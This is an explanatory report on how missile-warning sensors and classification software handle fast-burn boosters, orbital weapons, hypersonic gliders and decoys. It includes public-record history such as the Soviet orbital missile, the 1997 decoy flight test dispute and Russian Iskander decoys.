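The largest error in the impact estimate comes from what happens between the last look and burnout. If both missiles finish at 7.2 kilometres per second, the slow-burning one gains an average of about 0.24 kilometres per second between looks and the fast-burning one gains about 1. Small differences in final speed greatly change a missile's range. Stopping the engine of the study's 240-second liquid-fuel missile 15 seconds early would cut its range by more than half.

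Radar can later correct the trajectory estimate, because it tracks the missile after the plume has gone. A warning crew also has more time than an interceptor, which must reach the missile before burnout. But a fast-burn missile lengthens the wait between the last infrared data and the first radar contact, and until then the crew has only the poorer infrared estimate.

### What staring sensors change

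A staring sensor watches the same area continuously instead of sweeping across it. The current SBIRS satellites carry both staring and scanning sensors. Their actual performance is secret, so Barton and colleagues analysed a hypothetical modern system that views the whole visible Earth once a second, with a position error below 300 metres. It would get 50 looks at the missile with a 70-second burn, about twice as many as the old scanner got at the one with a 300-second burn.

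The modern sensor restores much of the lost precision. It would get about 27 looks at the fast missile's second stage, measure its acceleration to within about 2 metres per second squared, and distinguish a 25-second stage from a 27-second one. An additional telescope taking 30 images a second would collect 1,500 looks over the visible burn, but it could not follow widely separated launches at the same time, so many missiles in a large attack would have to be tracked without it.

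Ground software has to be able to use the extra data. DOT&E's *SBIRS High*, which covers tests in 2016, reports that new software let the main ground station integrate data from the staring sensors for the first time. A later version, then due in 2018, was meant to find dimmer targets and point the staring sensors automatically, to improve tracking and impact prediction. The testers used real events, simulations and playbacks of earlier recordings. The recordings help to test new software on familiar missiles, but testers could have included a fast-burn missile only by simulating it.

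Faster sensors do not give the software more time before burnout, and they can tempt designers to decide on less evidence. Barton and colleagues estimate that a modern system could predict a solid-fuel missile's path well enough to fire an interceptor 45 seconds after the missile's launch, compared with 65 seconds for the old scanner. At 45 seconds the first stage is still burning, so there has been no staging event to help identify the missile. In its 2025 study, APS suggests that machine learning might speed up the estimate, but says nobody has quantified the gain. A warning model can partly avoid the problem of limited early evidence by revising its first label as each stage burns out.

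### Which states have changed their boosters

North Korea has made the clearest recent move to solid fuel. The National Research Council warned in 2012 that North Korea might make this change to frustrate US defences. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 first flew in 2023, and APS considers it probably deployed. Its flights show that North Korea can build a solid-fuel missile, but the 170-second burn time in the public studies is still an assumption.

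Two successors have followed. The Hwasong-19 flew once, in October 2024. North Korea presented the Hwasong-20 as a road-mobile, solid-fuel missile in October 2025, according to 38 North's *New Missiles But Fewer Launches* (2026). It had tested the missile's motor on the ground, according to the Arms Control Association's *North and South Korea Invest in New Missiles*, but had still not flown the missile by April 2026, according to 38 North's *A New Rocket Motor Further Muddles North Korea’s Solid-Propellant ICBM Outlook* (2026).

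North Korea claims 1,960 kilonewtons of thrust for the Hwasong-20's first-stage motor and 2,500 for another motor that it announced in March 2026, an increase of about 28 per cent. For a given type and amount of propellant, burn time is inversely proportional to thrust, so a stage that burned for 65 seconds would burn for about 51 seconds at the higher thrust. But the new motor may be longer and hold more propellant, in which case its burn time might not fall at all. According to 38 North, the most likely purpose is to carry heavier payloads, perhaps several warheads, since even the Hwasong-18 can probably reach the whole continental United States. The thrust figures are therefore weak evidence of a shorter boost phase, even if they are true.

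North Korea has continued testing, and announced a successful missile test in October 2026 (Zwirko, 2026, *Kim Jong Un opens new weapons museum*). Satellite images suggest that it also ran a long-range missile engine on the ground in November (Zwirko, 2026, *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine*). Outsiders can learn something about thrust and burn time from a ground test, but not how the plume changes as a missile climbs through thinner air.

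Russia's Yars missile, in service since about 2010, uses solid fuel and so probably burns for much less time than the old SS-18. Sarmat, the SS-18's intended replacement, uses liquid fuel. President Putin said in 2018 that Sarmat had a short boost phase that would make it harder to intercept. There appears to be no official public burn time for either missile, so his claim could mean that Sarmat burns for much less than five minutes or only slightly less.

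China has added the solid-fuel DF-31 and DF-41 to its older liquid-fuel DF-5. Even for the DF-5, the published burn-time estimates that Barton and colleagues collected range from 230 to 255 seconds. A developer simulating any of these missiles from public information would have to train the detector on a range of burn times.

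## Orbital bombardment and hypersonic gliders

Even a fast-burn missile coasts once its engines stop, so warning software can calculate where its warheads will land. That calculation fails for a weapon that goes into orbit or glides through the upper atmosphere. Such a weapon can launch on a rocket whose plume is already in the signature library, but its speed at burnout does not determine the path it then flies.

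### Predicting an impact point

A ballistic warhead's position and velocity at burnout fix the rest of its path. Let V be its speed, V_c the speed of a circular orbit at the same height, γ its angle of climb, and Q = V²/V_c². The warhead falls back to its burnout height after travelling through an angle Φ, measured from the centre of the Earth, where

tan(Φ/2) = (Q × sin γ × cos γ) / (1 − Q × cos² γ)

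Multiplying Φ in radians by the Earth's radius gives the distance over the ground. Software then adds the last part of the fall and allows for the Earth's rotation and air drag.

Suppose a missile's engines stop at a height of 200 kilometres, when it is moving at 7 kilometres per second and climbing at 24 degrees. A circular orbit at that height requires 7.78 kilometres per second. The missile's warhead will travel about 9,500 kilometres before falling back to that height. An error of 10 metres per second in the measured speed moves the predicted impact point by nearly 60 kilometres, so the prediction can identify the country under attack but not the base.

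If the missile levels off and reaches 7.78 kilometres per second, Q is 1 and γ is 0. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, because a vehicle in a circular orbit comes down only when a braking rocket fires. At a height of 240 kilometres it passes over about 7.5 kilometres of ground every second, so braking one minute later moves the impact point by about 450 kilometres. Until it brakes, software can predict only a long strip of possible targets beneath the orbit. Missilery.info's *R-36 strategic missile system with 8K69 orbital missile* lists this unpredictability among the advantages of the Soviet Union's orbital missile.

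Orbital weapons and hypersonic gliders can both cause concept shift in a model that judges threats from burnout data, because the correct answer can differ for the same speed and direction. An orbital weapon can match a satellite at burnout. A glider can match a ballistic missile on a low path, but it comes down early and then uses lift to stay in the upper atmosphere, where it can turn.

### The Soviet orbital missile

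In the early 1960s the main US warning radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, stood along the northern edge of North America and beyond. They faced the Arctic because the shortest route from the Soviet Union crossed it, and US planners hoped they would give 30 minutes' warning. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev said in March 1962 that Soviet missiles could also come from the opposite direction, and that "global missiles cannot be spotted in time to prepare any measures against them."

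Three Soviet design bureaus offered missiles for orbital bombardment. The military chose Mikhail Yangel's R-36-O, a version of the SS-9 intercontinental missile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* (2005). Its upper stages put a warhead of two to three megatons into a low orbit, and a braking rocket then fired for one minute to bring it down. This became known as fractional orbital bombardment, because the warhead lands before it completes an orbit. Test flights began in December 1965.

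The CIA tracked the test flights, but US intelligence was unsure for a time whether the missile was meant to enter orbit or only to fly unusually low, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

The Soviet Union put its first orbital bombardment unit on duty on 25 August 1969 and built 18 silos near the Tyuratam test range. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) dates the deployment to 1967, but that was a year of heavy testing, and Missilery.info also gives the 1969 date. The warhead typically missed by more than three miles, which made it useless against hardened missile silos. US planners expected the Soviet Union to use it against command centres in and around Washington, to prevent an order to retaliate. A small attack of this kind would do the most damage if the warning system missed or misread it.

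The southern route was slow. A flight from Tyuratam to the central United States covers about 10,400 kilometres going north and 29,600 going south. In a low orbit, the northern route takes about 23 minutes and the southern about 66, not counting the ascent and final descent. An ordinary missile takes about half an hour. The southern route was therefore an advantage only if nobody noticed the launch or nobody understood it.

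Infrared satellites made the launch much harder to miss. The United States launched the first satellite in its experimental MIDAS series in 1960, and the Defense Support Program followed in 1970, about a year after the Soviet missiles went on duty. Each Defense Support Program satellite had a constant view of about a third of the globe, according to Satellite Observation's *Detecting hypersonics* (2018). These satellites could detect a rocket's plume whichever way the rocket turned, but they could not track a cold warhead coasting in orbit. The orbital threat was not the only reason the United States wanted such satellites, since radars also gave very little warning of ordinary missiles.

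Radar coverage of the south improved less. A large radar at Eglin in Florida has faced south since 1969, but it mainly tracks satellites. None of the early warning radars listed in STRATCOM's 2011 instruction is in the southern United States. If a weapon came from the south, the second sensor needed for dual phenomenology might confirm the attack very late.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet government argued that a weapon that never completed an orbit was legal. SALT II, signed in 1979, banned "fractional orbital missiles" by name. It required the Soviet Union to eliminate 12 of its 18 launchers and allowed it to convert the other six for missile tests, according to the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The treaty never entered into force, but the Soviet Union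 took the last of the missiles off duty in early 1983. By then it could make a surprise attack more easily with submarine-launched missiles.

### China's 2021 test and the forecasts for 2035

China worked on an orbital missile called the DF-6 between 1965 and 1973, according to ROLES, a research programme at the University of Tokyo. *The Fractional Orbital Bombardment System* (New Space Economy, 2024) describes how China returned to the idea in 2021 with a test that combined an orbital flight and a hypersonic glider. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the vehicle flew nearly 25,000 miles through space before it re-entered and hit a target. That distance is about the circumference of the Earth, so the vehicle completed almost a whole orbit. China's foreign ministry described the reported event as a routine test of a reusable spacecraft.

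An orbital bombardment system that carries a hypersonic glider is harder to predict than either weapon alone. Before braking, the vehicle could land almost anywhere beneath its orbit, and afterwards it could glide away from the orbit's ground track.

DIA (2025), the Defense Intelligence Agency's public chart of missile threats to the United States, shows no country with fractional orbital weapons in service. The agency forecasts that by 2035 China will have 60 and Russia fewer than 12. China's 60 would be about 9 per cent of the 700 intercontinental missiles the agency expects it to have, including the orbital ones. The agency published the chart to show what the Golden Dome defence would face, and gives no range of uncertainty for the 60. Russia has also returned to the southern route and tested a weapon for it in May 2026, according to FPRI.

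### When an attack looks like a satellite launch

An orbital weapon and a satellite need the same speed at the same height, so the rockets that carry them have to do nearly the same work and may even be the same type. The Soviet Union launched military satellites on the Tsyklon, a close relative of its orbital missile.

Satellites usually launch from a known space centre, often after public notice, while weapons are more likely to launch from a silo or a mobile launcher. These clues help, but a state could launch a weapon from a space centre, or announce a satellite launch and put something else on the rocket. Direction is a weak clue because many observation satellites also go into near-polar orbits.

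Training would strongly push a model toward classifying the launch of an orbital weapon as harmless. Every launch to orbit in its recent training data carried a satellite or another peaceful or non-nuclear payload, and the number of those launches keeps growing. If the data include 1,000 orbital launches and no attacks among them, the model can classify all 1,000 correctly by labeling anything that reaches orbit as benign. Engineers could add simulated orbital attacks, but these might be identical to the real, harmless launches until the braking rocket fires.

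That second burn is the clearest sign of an attack, but it is small and may occur far from any area that the sensors monitor closely. In the Soviet design it lasted one minute, so a sensor that scans every 10 seconds would have about six chances to record it, and only if the exhaust were bright enough to see against the Earth. Software would then need to connect the burn with an object launched up to an hour earlier.

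### How a glider flies

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) simulates a glider resembling the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle of about one tonne. A large three-stage rocket carries the glider above the atmosphere. The glider then falls back in, pulls up, and begins a nearly level glide 10.1 minutes after launch and 3,100 kilometres from the launch site. At that point it is 49 kilometres high, moving at 6.1 kilometres per second, and can glide for about another 7,600 kilometres. Software that expected a ballistic fall would put the impact point thousands of kilometres short of where the glider could go.

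Drag gradually reduces this uncertainty. A glider's lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, is the lift it produces divided by the drag it suffers, and Tracy and Wright use 2.6. The equations in the online supplement to Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, lead to a simple formula for the distance a glider covers while slowing from speed V₁ to V₂:

distance = (L/D) × (R/2) × ln[(1 − V₂²/V_c²) / (1 − V₁²/V_c²)]

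Here R is the distance from the Earth's centre and V_c is about 7.9 kilometres per second. A glider that slows from 6 kilometres per second to 1.6 covers about 6,800 kilometres. Once it has slowed to 3.5 kilometres per second, it has about 1,500 kilometres left. Turning shortens the path further, because the glider must roll and use some of its lift to push sideways. A tracking program can therefore draw a boundary around the possible targets and shrink it as the glider slows, but it needs a good estimate of L/D, which a foreign government is unlikely to publish.

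Russia announced in December 2019 that its Avangard glider had entered service. Avangard rides on the SS-19, a Soviet-era missile whose plume US satellites have had decades to record. A model could identify the booster correctly and still predict the wrong path, as with the orbital SS-9. China paraded the DF-17, a medium-range missile that carries a glider, in October 2019, and the Pentagon treats it as deployed. The Pentagon puts the range of the newer DF-27 at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. According to a DIA chart, China may have deployed a conventionally armed glider that can reach Alaska. DIA does not name the missile in the chart, but the DF-27's range would fit.

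DIA counts about 600 Chinese and 200 to 300 Russian "boosted hypersonic weapons" today, and expects 4,000 Chinese and 1,000 Russian ones by 2035. These totals overstate the number of gliders because they include manoeuvring missiles that are not gliders. Even so, growth on that scale would be a large prior shift for a model trained mostly on ballistic flights.

### The radar horizon

A radar on the ground cannot see through the Earth. If R is the Earth's radius and h is a target's height, the greatest distance over the ground at which a radar at sea level has a clear line to the target is

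d = R × arccos[R / (R + h)]

The Earth's curvature limits a ground radar's line of sight to about 800 kilometres for a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres, and to about 3,600 kilometres for a warhead at 1,200 kilometres. The atmosphere bends radar beams slightly, which adds a little to both distances.

If the radar stands beside the target, a warhead on an efficient 10,000-kilometre flight comes over the radar's horizon at a height of about 1,200 kilometres, which leaves about 11 minutes of warning. A glider at 6 kilometres per second leaves a little over two minutes, because it has only 800 kilometres to cover from the horizon to the target.

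| Approaching object | Height | Radar horizon | Speed | Time until it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead on a 10,000 km flight | 1,200 km | 3,600 km | Rises as it falls | About 11 minutes |
| Weapon in low orbit | 240 km | 1,700 km | 7.5 km/s over the ground | About 4 minutes |
| Fast glider | 50 km | 800 km | 6 km/s | About 2 minutes |
| Slower glider near the end of its flight | 37 km | 690 km | 3.5 km/s | About 3 minutes |

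The figure for the orbital weapon is close to the five minutes that Soviet planners expected the United States to have on the northern route.

Radars far in front of the target give more warning time. A radar 3,000 kilometres ahead could detect a glider passing overhead about 10 minutes before impact, or earlier if the glider then slowed down. But an attacker might steer the glider around the radar, which is easier at low heights. A single radar with a view in every direction covers about 40 million square kilometres at a height of 1,200 kilometres, but only about 2 million at 50 kilometres.

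The total warning is longer than these short times, because satellites should see the booster at launch. Tracy and Wright also found that a glider takes longer to arrive than a ballistic missile on a low path when both use the same rocket. But defenders lose the long period in which radar would normally confirm the attack and refine the predicted target. Infrared satellites have to cover that period, so it matters how well they can see a glider.

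### The dispute over visibility

GAO describes the new hypersonic weapons as "not easily detected, identified, or tracked" by current warning satellites, and reports that the Pentagon thinks existing systems may not be able to give effective warning of them. The Mitchell Institute (2022), which promotes air and space power, writes that China and Russia designed several long-range missiles to evade those satellites.

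*Getting on Track* (Dahlgren, 2023), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains why satellites in geosynchronous orbit can detect the hot plume of a glider's booster but cannot track the glider in detail afterwards. The glider is smaller than the area one pixel covers, so the sensor mixes its heat with that of its surroundings. Its appearance also changes with speed and viewing angle, and two satellites must see it at once to locate it. Four defence companies, including builders of tracking satellites, helped pay for the study, but these points follow from basic optics and geometry.

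Tracy and Wright reached a more optimistic conclusion by calculating how hot a glider gets. Friction and compressed air heat its skin to well over 1,000 kelvin, so it radiates strongly in the infrared. They estimated that the old Defense Support Program satellites could detect a glider starting at 6 kilometres per second for 19 minutes, covering about three-quarters of its maximum range. A sensor like those of SBIRS, the current system, would detect it for almost the entire glide, assuming Barton and colleagues' estimated threshold of 6,000 watts per steradian.

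Candler and Leyva (2022) challenged the calculation in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission From a Generic Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, which simulated airflow around the same shape. They found that Tracy and Wright had in effect pointed the glider's nose only 5.5 degrees above its direction of travel. At that angle, the upper surface meets the oncoming air and gets hotter, but L/D is only 0.40, far too low to keep the glider up. At the proper angle of about 14 degrees, the upper surface is sheltered and cooler. The heating formula Tracy and Wright used also overestimated temperatures. Finally, a glider of this mass and drag would fly higher, in thinner air, which would make it cooler still.

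| Estimate for a glider at 6 km/s, seen from above | Height | Brightness in the older satellites' band | Brightness in the SBIRS band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracy and Wright | 49.7 km | 43 kW/sr | 370 kW/sr |
| Candler and Leyva, same height | 49.7 km | 4.9 kW/sr | 29 kW/sr |
| Candler and Leyva, corrected height | 57.1 km | 2.95 kW/sr | 22.1 kW/sr |
| Estimated detection threshold | | 20 kW/sr | 6 kW/sr |

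According to the corrected figures, the older satellites would not have seen the glider, but SBIRS still should. The first result has mattered less since the Space Force retired the last two of the older satellites in September 2026.

Tracy and Wright (2023) replied in an article with the same title plus the words "A Response". They accepted that the new aerodynamic data were an improvement and stressed that a fast glider remains well above the SBIRS threshold, but they were less sure about speeds near Mach 5 (about 1.6 kilometres per second). They also noted that an earlier simulation of the same vehicle by Niu and colleagues gave about 100 kilowatts per steradian at 5.4 kilometres per second, compared with Candler and Leyva's figure of about 18 at that speed. A difference in height explains part of the gap, but nobody has explained the rest.

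Candler and Leyva found that a glider's brightness changes roughly linearly with speed between 3 and 6 kilometres per second. Extending the line through their values of 22.1 and 18 suggests that the glider would fall below the SBIRS threshold somewhere between 3 and 4 kilometres per second. If this rough two-point estimate is right, the glider could disappear with about 1,500 kilometres still to fly. With Tracy and Wright's original figures, it would disappear at 1.6 kilometres per second, when it could travel only about 400 kilometres farther and 200 to either side.

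The two camps also disagree about why people consider gliders hard to see. Tracy and Wright argue that weapons developers exaggerated the advantages of gliders to win support and money. Candler and Leyva reject this, though their own results support the claim that SBIRS could detect a fast glider. That claim and GAO's statement could both be true. A sensor may detect a glider's heat under good conditions but fail to track it reliably over cloud, from one angle and among many other objects.

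A detector trained on missile plumes could also receive a usable signal from a glider and discard it as clutter, a problem neither side calculated. Candler and Leyva's glider gives off about 22,000 watts per steradian, less than a forty-fifth of the peak from an intercontinental missile's plume, and flies for perhaps 20 minutes without staging. Lowering the detector's brightness threshold would help it keep the signal but would also let in more false signals from sunlit clouds.

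Gliders also differ from one another in infrared brightness, so a library entry for one may be a poor guide to the next. In the supplement, Wright and Tracy calculate that doubling the lift-to-drag ratio would lower the surface temperature by only about 10 per cent. But brightness at short infrared wavelengths is very sensitive to temperature. By Planck's law, a 10 per cent drop, from 1,400 to 1,260 kelvin, cuts a surface's brightness at 2.5 micrometres by more than a third. Wright and Tracy also note that current American gliders are slower than the HTV-2 and so should be cooler and dimmer.

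### Satellite tracking of test flights

The United States has begun to collect measurements of hypersonic flights. In June 2024, two prototype Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor satellites observed their first hypersonic vehicle, which was launched from Wallops Island in Virginia. The Missile Defense Agency, which owns the satellites, reported that the sensors "successfully collected data after launch" and that it would spend several weeks assessing the results (Albon, 2024, *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch*).

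That statement does not establish how much of the flight the satellites tracked, how accurately they measured the path, or whether software found the vehicle without being given a location to search. The crews knew about the launch in advance. At the time, the United States had only ten tracking satellites in low orbit, including these two, and had to arrange for them to be above the test. The Space Development Agency, which owned the other eight, did not immediately confirm whether they had observed the flight.

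In March 2025 the Missile Defense Agency and the US Navy flew a manoeuvring hypersonic target near Hawaii. The destroyer USS Pinckney tracked it and simulated firing an interceptor. The test showed that a ship's radar can follow such a target once it is in view, but because the ship was near the flight path, it did not test the horizon problem that an attack on a distant city would pose. There appear to be no published figures for how accurately satellites have tracked any hypersonic vehicle or how often they have missed one.

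The recordings are still valuable to developers, who otherwise rely on simulations that can disagree by a factor of five. But each recording shows an American vehicle with a known shape on a planned route. To use it for a Chinese or Russian glider, developers have to estimate how that glider's shape, skin and speed differ, and they can check those estimates only if a satellite is in position to observe the foreign glider in flight.

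## Decoys and other penetration aids

A penetration aid is anything a missile carries to defeat tracking or interception. An ordinary ballistic missile can make its warhead hard to identify by releasing other objects along with it or by disguising it. Most public studies of penetration aids concern missile defence, where an interceptor has to pick out the warhead. Software that estimates the size of an attack has the same difficulty telling warheads from other objects.

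### What each kind confuses

*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) surveys an attacker's options. Eleven physicists and engineers wrote it, and its sponsors were a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of US missile defence plans. The table sorts the main types of countermeasure by the measurement each one confuses.

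| Penetration aid | What it does | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Replica decoy | Imitates a warhead | Identification by radar or infrared signature |
| Signature diversity | Makes every object look different | Any search for the odd one out |
| Anti-simulation | Makes the warhead resemble a decoy | Comparison with the warhead's known signature |
| Chaff | Fills a region with small radar reflectors | Radar measurements of where the warhead is |
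| Jammer or electronic decoy | Transmits masking or false signals | Radar range and the number of objects |
| Cooling or low-reflection surface | Weakens the warhead's signal | The distance at which a sensor can detect it |
| Manoeuvre | Changes the warhead's path | The predicted point of impact or interception |

A replica decoy has to copy a warhead's signature well. In anti-simulation, the attacker instead makes the warhead resemble a cheap decoy, for example by enclosing it in a balloon and releasing empty balloons beside it. The warhead then no longer matches its entry in the signature library, even if that entry was recorded accurately.

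Let π be the share of objects in a cluster that are warheads. After a measurement x, the chance that a given object is a warhead is

P(warhead | x) = π × P(x | warhead) / [π × P(x | warhead) + (1 − π) × P(x | decoy)]

If the disguise is perfect, P(x | warhead) equals P(x | decoy), so the probability that an object is a warhead stays at π. When one object in ten is a warhead, each object still has a 10 per cent chance of being one after the sensor has observed it. Retraining can help a model recognise the plume of a new rocket motor, but it cannot help here because the data contain no difference between warheads and decoys. The defender needs another kind of measurement, such as how much each object slows in the air. Air slows light decoys more than heavy warheads, but an ordinary intercontinental warhead spends less than a minute in the lowest 100 kilometres of the atmosphere.

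### Why decoys cannot hide a launch

A long-range missile releases its decoys after its engines have stopped, when infrared satellites have already had minutes to record the exhaust plume. Decoys therefore hinder attack characterisation much more than detection.

Suppose ten missiles each release one warhead and nine decoys. Software labels 95 per cent of warheads correctly and mistakes 10 per cent of decoys for warheads. On average, it will report 9.5 real warheads and nine false ones, a total of 18.5 in an attack that contains ten. If the decoys are unfamiliar and the software mistakes half of them for warheads, the average total will rise to 54.5. The satellites will count ten missiles in both cases.

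Anti-simulation can cause errors that don't show up in the total count. Suppose an attack contains 10 disguised warheads and 90 decoys. If the software recognises only 30 per cent of the warheads and still mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for warheads, it will report three real warheads and nine false ones. The total of 12 looks about right, but most of the reported warheads are decoys. An interceptor crew would waste most of its shots. A warning crew would be less affected, because decoys travel close to the warhead and would indicate roughly the same target.

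Analysts can reduce the miscounting that decoys cause by identifying the missile type from its plume. If they know that the type carries at most one warhead, they can rule out 54 warheads from ten missiles. This check fails for a new type whose payload nobody has observed.

Jamming could affect warning more directly by delaying the radar's confirmation of an infrared report. But a country launching a satellite has no reason to jam a radar, so a crew that recognised the jamming would also gain evidence of hostile intent.

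### How hard good decoys are to build

Sessler and colleagues concluded that any country able to deploy a long-range missile could also deploy countermeasures that would defeat the national missile defence the United States was then planning. They used only open literature, but said that classified information would not significantly change their conclusions. They argued in part that because the United States had already chosen its sensors and interceptors, an attacker could study the design and adapt to it before the system was ready.

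Supporters of missile defence objected that this set no limit on an attacker's technical skill. They argued that a country might build a missile and still fail to design, test and deploy decoys that worked. General Ronald Kadish, who directed the programme, defended it more narrowly, describing its purpose as stopping a limited attack with "unsophisticated countermeasures" by states such as North Korea, Iran and Iraq (Kadish, 2000).

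A member of the study group explained in the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* that the group assumed a country's decoys would be about as advanced as its missiles. Because a state might develop decoys unobserved, the group also thought that planners should consider what a state could build, not only what others had seen it build. The US intelligence community had similarly judged in 1999 that countermeasures would be available to emerging missile states.

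Neither argument shows how well an untested decoy would work. The best public evidence comes from an American test in which some decoys did not behave as their makers expected.

### The flight test of June 1997

On 24 June 1997, in Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), the Pentagon launched a mock warhead and a set of decoys into space, and a separate rocket carrying an infrared sensor to observe them. Boeing had built the sensor for a proposed interceptor, and its subcontractor TRW had written software to tell the warhead from the decoys. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) describes the test and the dispute that followed.

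GAO lists nine objects: the mock warhead and eight decoys, made up of three rigid replicas and five balloons of various sizes. Pentagon investigators later counted nine decoys, possibly because they included the vehicle that had carried the objects into space. One medium balloon inflated only partly and ended up in the wrong place, and the small replica moved differently than expected.

TRW's software first extracted features, or key characteristics, from each object's infrared signal over time. It then compared them with reference data, the features that each object should display. Finally, it ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. TRW had produced the reference data by running 1,000 simulations of the objects and the sensor. The method therefore depended on simulated examples much as a modern neural network can.

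The contractors reported in August 1997 that the software had picked out the mock warhead. They had run it on the ground after the flight, and a Boeing engineer had tracked the objects by hand. The sensor had not cooled properly and its power supply was noisy, so its rate of false detections was more than 200 times Boeing's limit. The analysis used about a third of the signals, which matches other published figures of 17 seconds of data analysed and about 54 seconds collected.

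Near the end of the flight, the software sharply raised the rank of one decoy. TRW then changed the model that generated the reference data, and with the new data the importance of the mock warhead increased. Engineers normally improve software after an experiment, but once they have adjusted the expected features to fit a flight, that flight no longer tests how the software handles unfamiliar objects.

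The result would have been weak evidence even without those problems, because it came from a single flight and a random choice among nine objects would pick the warhead 11 per cent of the time.

### Schwartz, Postol and the reviews

Before the flight, Nira Schwartz, an engineer TRW hired in 1995, had evaluated a proposed addition to the software, a filter for extracting further features. She told the company in February 1996 that the filter did not work, and TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud on the government's behalf. TRW dropped the filter that October because it needed more computing power than the interceptor had, so the filter was not used in the flight. Schwartz later widened her suit to allege that TRW had misrepresented both its basic software and the IFT-1A results.

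The Pentagon asked the Phase One Engineering Team, a group that drew on government-funded research centres, to review the software. In January 1999, the five scientists on the panel reported that it was well designed and worked properly but needed some refinement. They also called it fragile because it was unlikely to work well if the reference data did not closely match what the sensor detected. Good reference data required accurate knowledge of the targets, the viewing angle and the timing of the encounter, which the scientists warned might not always be available.

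A mismatch between the reference data and real warheads can cause a large rise in errors. In a hypothetical example, the reference data give warheads an average value of 10 for some feature and decoys an average of 14, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at 12 mislabels about 2 per cent of warheads as decoys. If real warheads average 13 with the same spread, the threshold mislabels about 84 per cent of them.

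The panel had also relied on signals that Boeing and TRW had processed, and had built its reference data from 200 of TRW's simulations. GAO wrote that the panel had therefore neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim. The Justice Department decided in March 1999 not to join Schwartz's suit. A court dismissed the suit in 2003, partly because the Pentagon invoked state secrets and withheld classified documents.

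Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who co-wrote *Countermeasures*, wrote to the White House in May 2000 that the simplest decoys could defeat the system. He said that the objects in IFT-1A showed no differences the sensor could use to tell them apart, and that the programme office and its contractors had tampered with the data to hide this. He also called the panel's review faulty.

In two reports of February 2002, GAO found that the contractors had disclosed the main results and limitations to the programme office, though sometimes in vague terms such as "excellent". The reports did not settle whether the software could tell the objects apart, because nobody had independently verified that claim and GAO did not have the resources to rerun the software. Subrata Ghoshroy, the lead technical analyst on GAO's team, accused the agency of hiding evidence that the contractors had made false statements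 and manipulated data (Ghoshroy, 2005). GAO denied the accusation.

The last official inquiry was *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007), which the Pentagon commissioned from the director of one of its research offices. It cleared two of the panel's scientists of misconduct. Critics had argued that up to 11 further seconds of data were usable and would have made the software choose a decoy. An analysis for the inquiry found about seven usable seconds, during which the software continued to rank the mock warhead first while its estimate for one decoy rose steeply. Godfrey also found that the signals oscillated regularly, which Postol had said they did not.

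However, Godfrey sided partly with the critics on the central claim, that the flight had demonstrated the software's ability to discriminate. He wrote that such statements "seem overly broad" and that the data did not fully support them. None of the federal inquiries found fraud. The evidence that the software was fragile came from the panel that defended it, and does not depend on fraud.

### Fewer decoys in later tests

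The programme office had planned to fly the same nine objects in the first two attempts to intercept a warhead, but it cut the set to two before the tests took place in October 1999 and January 2000.

| Object | Flown in IFT-1A | Planned for the first two intercept tests | Flown in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock warhead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium replicas | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Small replica | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Small balloons | 2 | 2 | 0 |
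| Medium balloons | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Large balloon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 2 |

Postol thought the office had removed the decoys to hide the sensor's weakness. Officials told GAO that they had followed the advice of an independent panel led by Larry Welch, which wanted the programme to show it could hit a simple target before adding complications. Testing in that order is sensible, and the panel's advice explains much of the change.

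The contractors, Boeing and TRW, gave another reason in December 1997, when they advised that each added object raised the risk that something would differ from what the software expected. They pointed to the balloon that had not inflated fully and the replica that had moved strangely. These accidents support both sides in the argument over how hard decoys are to build. Even American engineers could not deploy simple decoys reliably, but a badly deployed decoy still worried the people who had to recognise it.

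The Pentagon and the contractors dismissed GAO's findings as irrelevant because the government had since chosen a different interceptor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*. Raytheon, which built that interceptor, had wanted to keep all nine objects and was confident of finding the warhead among them. One of its reasons for keeping them was that a different set would require software changes, so its design was also at least partly tailored to particular targets.

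The engineering panel had predicted that TRW's software would succeed in the next test if the objects deployed as expected, because the sensor had already observed them in IFT-1A. This would be like testing a machine learning model on its training data. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Assessment* later described the first four intercept tests as essentially repeats of one another. Success in such tests would show that the interceptor could reach and hit a target, but would provide little evidence of how it would respond to an adversary's own decoys.

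### Russian missiles over Ukraine

In a war, the attacker chooses which objects the detection software has to identify. Russia's Iskander-M, a ground-launched ballistic missile with a range of up to 500 kilometres, is the best publicly documented example of a missile changing while its opponent watched. Russia's heavy use of the missile early in the 2022 invasion revealed that some Iskanders carried decoys, according to *TWZ*. Each missile can carry six decoys.

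The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), who reports to Congress on US aid to Ukraine, wrote that Ukrainian crews were struggling to use the US-made Patriot system against ballistic missiles. The Inspector General attributed this to "recent" Russian improvements that let the missiles manoeuvre and change trajectory. On 28 June 2025, Ukraine shot down only one of seven missiles. The War Zone's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* traces this passage to information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

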